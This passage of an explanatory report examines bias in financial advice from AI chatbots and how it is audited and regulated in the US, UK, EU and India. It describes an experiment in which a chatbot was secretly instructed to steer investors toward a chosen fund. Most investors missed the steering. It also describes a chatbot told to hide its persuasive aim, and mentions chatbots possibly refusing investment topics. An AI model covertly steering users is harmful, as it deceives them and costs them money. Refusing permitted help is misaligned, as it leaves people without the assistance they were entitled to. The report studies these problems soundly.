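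OpenAI may now be able to compare what ChatGPT recommended with what users then did, for those who have connected their financial accounts to it. Outsiders would need the company's cooperation, or volunteers willing to share private conversations about money.

The law gives outsiders limited access to the records and data they need to check these services. The FCA can demand records from firms it authorises, but it doesn't authorise the companies behind general chatbots to give advice. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but this covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it as one of these.

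### How poorly people notice skewed advice

Audits would matter less if users could spot bad advice themselves. In April and May 2026, Greubel and colleagues ran an experiment with a chatbot set up to promote one of two index funds. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 acted as investors and the others played advisers or banks.

Each investor received 100 tokens in each of six rounds and chose a fixed number to invest each time. The investor then picked one of two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 tokens per purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 tokens and 3%. For someone who invested all 100 tokens, the amounts left after both fees, before any change in the index, would be:

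Fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2

Fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2

The index multiplies both figures equally, so Fund B is better for this investor whatever the market does. For someone who invests 45 tokens, Fund A is better, with 39.1 against 37.8, and Fund B becomes better above about 67 tokens. Each investor therefore always had one wrong choice, regardless of their attitude to risk, which is rarely true of real financial advice.

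The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini. The researchers instructed it to promote a randomly chosen fund without telling the investors about the instruction.

| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, which had a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid if the investor chose the promoted fund | 80.1% | 48.8% |

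*Percentage of investors who chose the better fund. Without any advice, 63.7% did.*

When the researchers asked the model to identify the better fund in 1,000 test cases, with no instruction to promote either, it was right 99% of the time. The investors seem to have barely noticed the steering. Those whom the chatbot had steered towards the worse fund rated its advice 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.08 for the others.

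This result shows that people can miss bad advice even when they have every number needed to check it. A woman advised to hold 68% in shares has no such numbers and no second answer to compare it with. Asking again as a man wouldn't help much, because single answers vary too much by chance. The steering here was deliberate, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots give skewed advice or how much harm an accidental bias does.

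The low stakes may have exaggerated the effect. Choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average under the experiment's payment formula. Some people who skipped the arithmetic when only pennies were at stake might do it for their life savings, though real fees are harder to compare.

#### When disclosure works

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank could gain from their choice, but not which fund it would gain from. That may be why the disclosure made no detectable difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some British participants were shown a chatbot's actual instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its aim. This made the chatbot less persuasive. The experiment wasn't about finance, but the contrast suggests that people need to know the direction of a bias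 before they can correct for it.

If someone has written an instruction for an AI system to favour a product, the company can disclose it. A bias from training has no such instruction behind it, and the company can't warn users about the bias's direction until someone has measured it. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required a notice telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, but this notice reveals neither instructions to favour a product nor bias from training.

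### When a chatbot's answer counts as regulated advice

Financial regulation mostly applies to activities, whatever technology a company uses for them. The four jurisdictions define the activity differently:

| Jurisdiction | What counts as regulated investment advice | Main duties that follow |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Advising others about securities, as a business and for compensation | Fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act; brokers' recommendations come under Regulation Best Interest |
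| United Kingdom | Advising an investor, as a business, on the merits of a particular investment; for most authorised firms, only personal recommendations | Suitability rules and the Consumer Duty |
| European Union | A personal recommendation to buy, sell or hold specific financial instruments | Suitability, best interests and management of conflicts under a directive called MiFID II |
| India | Advising a client on securities or investment products for a fee, including financial planning | Risk profiling and suitability under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) |

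The definitions matter here because many bias audits measured the equity share. In the UK and the EU, "put 70% in shares" is normally generic advice, since it doesn't name an investment. A model could recommend 70% to men and 68% to women without giving regulated advice to either. If it added "in this Vanguard fund", it would come much closer to giving regulated advice. American law is broader, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long treated advice on whether to hold securities at all as potentially covered.

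#### Whether the duties reach a general chatbot

According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) currently considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. In October 2026, the FCA asked developers for clear and consistent disclaimers but set no deadline.

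Many consumers don't know what protection they have when they use AI for financial advice. In an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a larger survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% recognised that someone who acted on a general chatbot's investment advice would have no formal recourse.

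In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), the lawyer Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's position and argues that it deserves serious scrutiny. The wording of the law gives his view some support. Since 2018, most authorised firms have given regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation, but a company without authorisation is still subject to the older, wider test. A chatbot developer could therefore meet the definition with an answer that would not count as regulated advice from a bank. However, the law exempts some publications and information services whose main purpose isn't to give investment advice, and a developer might argue that a general chatbot resembles one of these.

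Mills found the current boundary broadly sound but noted that regulated firms can't easily offer the kind of personal help that unregulated chatbots already give. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that the review recommended a short study, within three to six months, of how general-purpose models outside the boundary affect consumers. The Treasury, not the FCA, has the power to move the boundary. An FCA official said in October that the regulator would not call for new legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

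Bringing chatbots under the suitability rules would give users protection and a way to complain. But developers might respond by stopping their chatbots from discussing investments. That would hurt people without an adviser the most, and only about 9% of British consumers use traditional advice.

Chatbots that act for their users may come under UK financial regulation sooner. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the rules could apply to technology companies whose systems arrange loans, make payments or invest on a consumer's behalf. The FCA published these expectations in November.

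The EU's MiFID II has no exemption for AI. Greubel and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that recommends a particular fund based on someone's circumstances would generally be giving investment advice. The firm responsible would then have to assess whether the fund suits the client and consider whether an equivalent product could meet the client's needs. Recommending only a provider, as the chatbot in their experiment did, might not count as investment advice.

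In the United States, the rules for a chatbot's developer depend largely on whether it is in the business of advising on securities and is compensated for that advice. Charging a monthly subscription for a general-purpose chatbot doesn't settle either question. Publishers of impersonal advice are exempt, but a chatbot's reply about someone's own finances is hard to describe as impersonal. Registered advisers and brokers that use a chatbot are clearly still bound by their usual duties. Brokers can't satisfy Regulation Best Interest through disclosure alone, and the SEC has stated that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products would not be in a customer's best interest.

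India's definition depends on whether a fee is charged, and it excludes advice that is widely available to the public through electronic media. A free chatbot is widely available, but each answer goes to one person, so it isn't clear how the exclusion applies. SEBI, the securities regulator, has clearer rules for the firms it registers. Since 2025, those firms have been responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, including tools from other companies, and investment advisers must tell clients how much they rely on AI.

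### Whether discrimination law covers advice

In the United States, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, race, age and several other characteristics, but it doesn't cover advice on how to invest savings. An older federal civil rights law bans racial discrimination in contracts, which might include a chatbot's terms of service. That law doesn't cover sex, and a claimant has to prove that race caused the treatment. Some states go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, for example, prohibits businesses from intentionally discriminating by sex or race in any of their services.

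Britain's Equality Act covers services to the public, whether or not the customer pays, so it can apply to advice as well as credit. EU directives on race and on sex also cover services available to the public. These laws distinguish two kinds of discrimination, which correspond quite closely to what the audits test. Giving a woman worse advice because her prompt says "I am a woman" would be direct discrimination. Giving all nurses worse advice, men included, could be indirect discrimination, because it mostly affects women. A company can defend indirect discrimination by showing that it used proportionate means to achieve a legitimate aim.

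Accurate group averages are a weak defence to a claim of direct discrimination. In 2011, the EU's highest court struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different prices, even though women live longer on average. A developer who cited accurate averages to defend a gender gap in advice might have difficulty in a European court.

A woman who claimed that a chatbot had discriminated against her would still have to show that its advice was worse. That would be hard if it had only recommended fewer shares, since such a portfolio is also safer. It would be easier if the advice had led to higher fees or failed to correct an error about a tax limit. She would also have to show what the chatbot would have told a man, which takes hundreds of replies. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim.

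India resembles the United States in this respect. The Reserve Bank of India's fair-practice rules bar lenders from discriminating by sex, caste or religion. The constitution's ban on discrimination mainly binds the state, and no general statute extends it to private financial advice. A lender that refused loans to Scheduled Caste applicants because of their caste would therefore break a specific rule, but a chatbot that gave Scheduled Caste users different investment advice might not.

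### Whether anyone must audit

Britain's Consumer Duty comes closest to requiring audits. It requires regulated firms to deliver good outcomes and to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse ones. A bank whose chatbot recommends investments would need evidence on whether this happens, and a paired-prompt audit is one way to get it. The FCA's good-practice examples, published in October, include testing whether results differ between customer groups, but they add no requirements, and the FCA plans no extra rules for AI. The Duty doesn't apply to a general chatbot that the FCA considers outside its remit.

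The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for uses it classes as high-risk, including a duty to examine training data for possible bias. Its list of these uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but, as Greubel and colleagues point out, doesn't expressly include personalised investment advice. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them for large-scale risks, but the Act doesn't prescribe a test of whether men and women get the same financial advice.

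US securities regulators can examine registered advisers and brokers, but federal law doesn't specifically require a bias audit of their chatbots. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology, including AI, but it withdrew them in 2025. Other fields have stronger rules. Most US mortgage lenders have to report the race, ethnicity and sex of applicants and the outcome of each application, so regulators and researchers can look for gaps between groups without the lender's permission. Nobody collects equivalent records for financial advice. In hiring, New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of automated tools since 2023.

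In India, registered investment advisers need a yearly audit of their compliance with SEBI's rules, including those on suitability. In June 2025, SEBI proposed guidelines for financial firms, including guidance on testing AI models and avoiding bias. Neither the audit requirement nor the proposed guidelines were designed for developers that aren't registered with SEBI.

Greubel and colleagues suggest a narrower check. If two products offer the same benefits and one always leaves the client with less money, a firm should not recommend the worse one without recording a reason specific to that client. The firm should also record the alternatives it considered. This rule would catch some biases toward particular products, such as a preference for an expensive fund over an identical cheaper one. It would not catch a gap between men's and women's portfolios in the percentage held in shares, because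 neither portfolio is better in every market.
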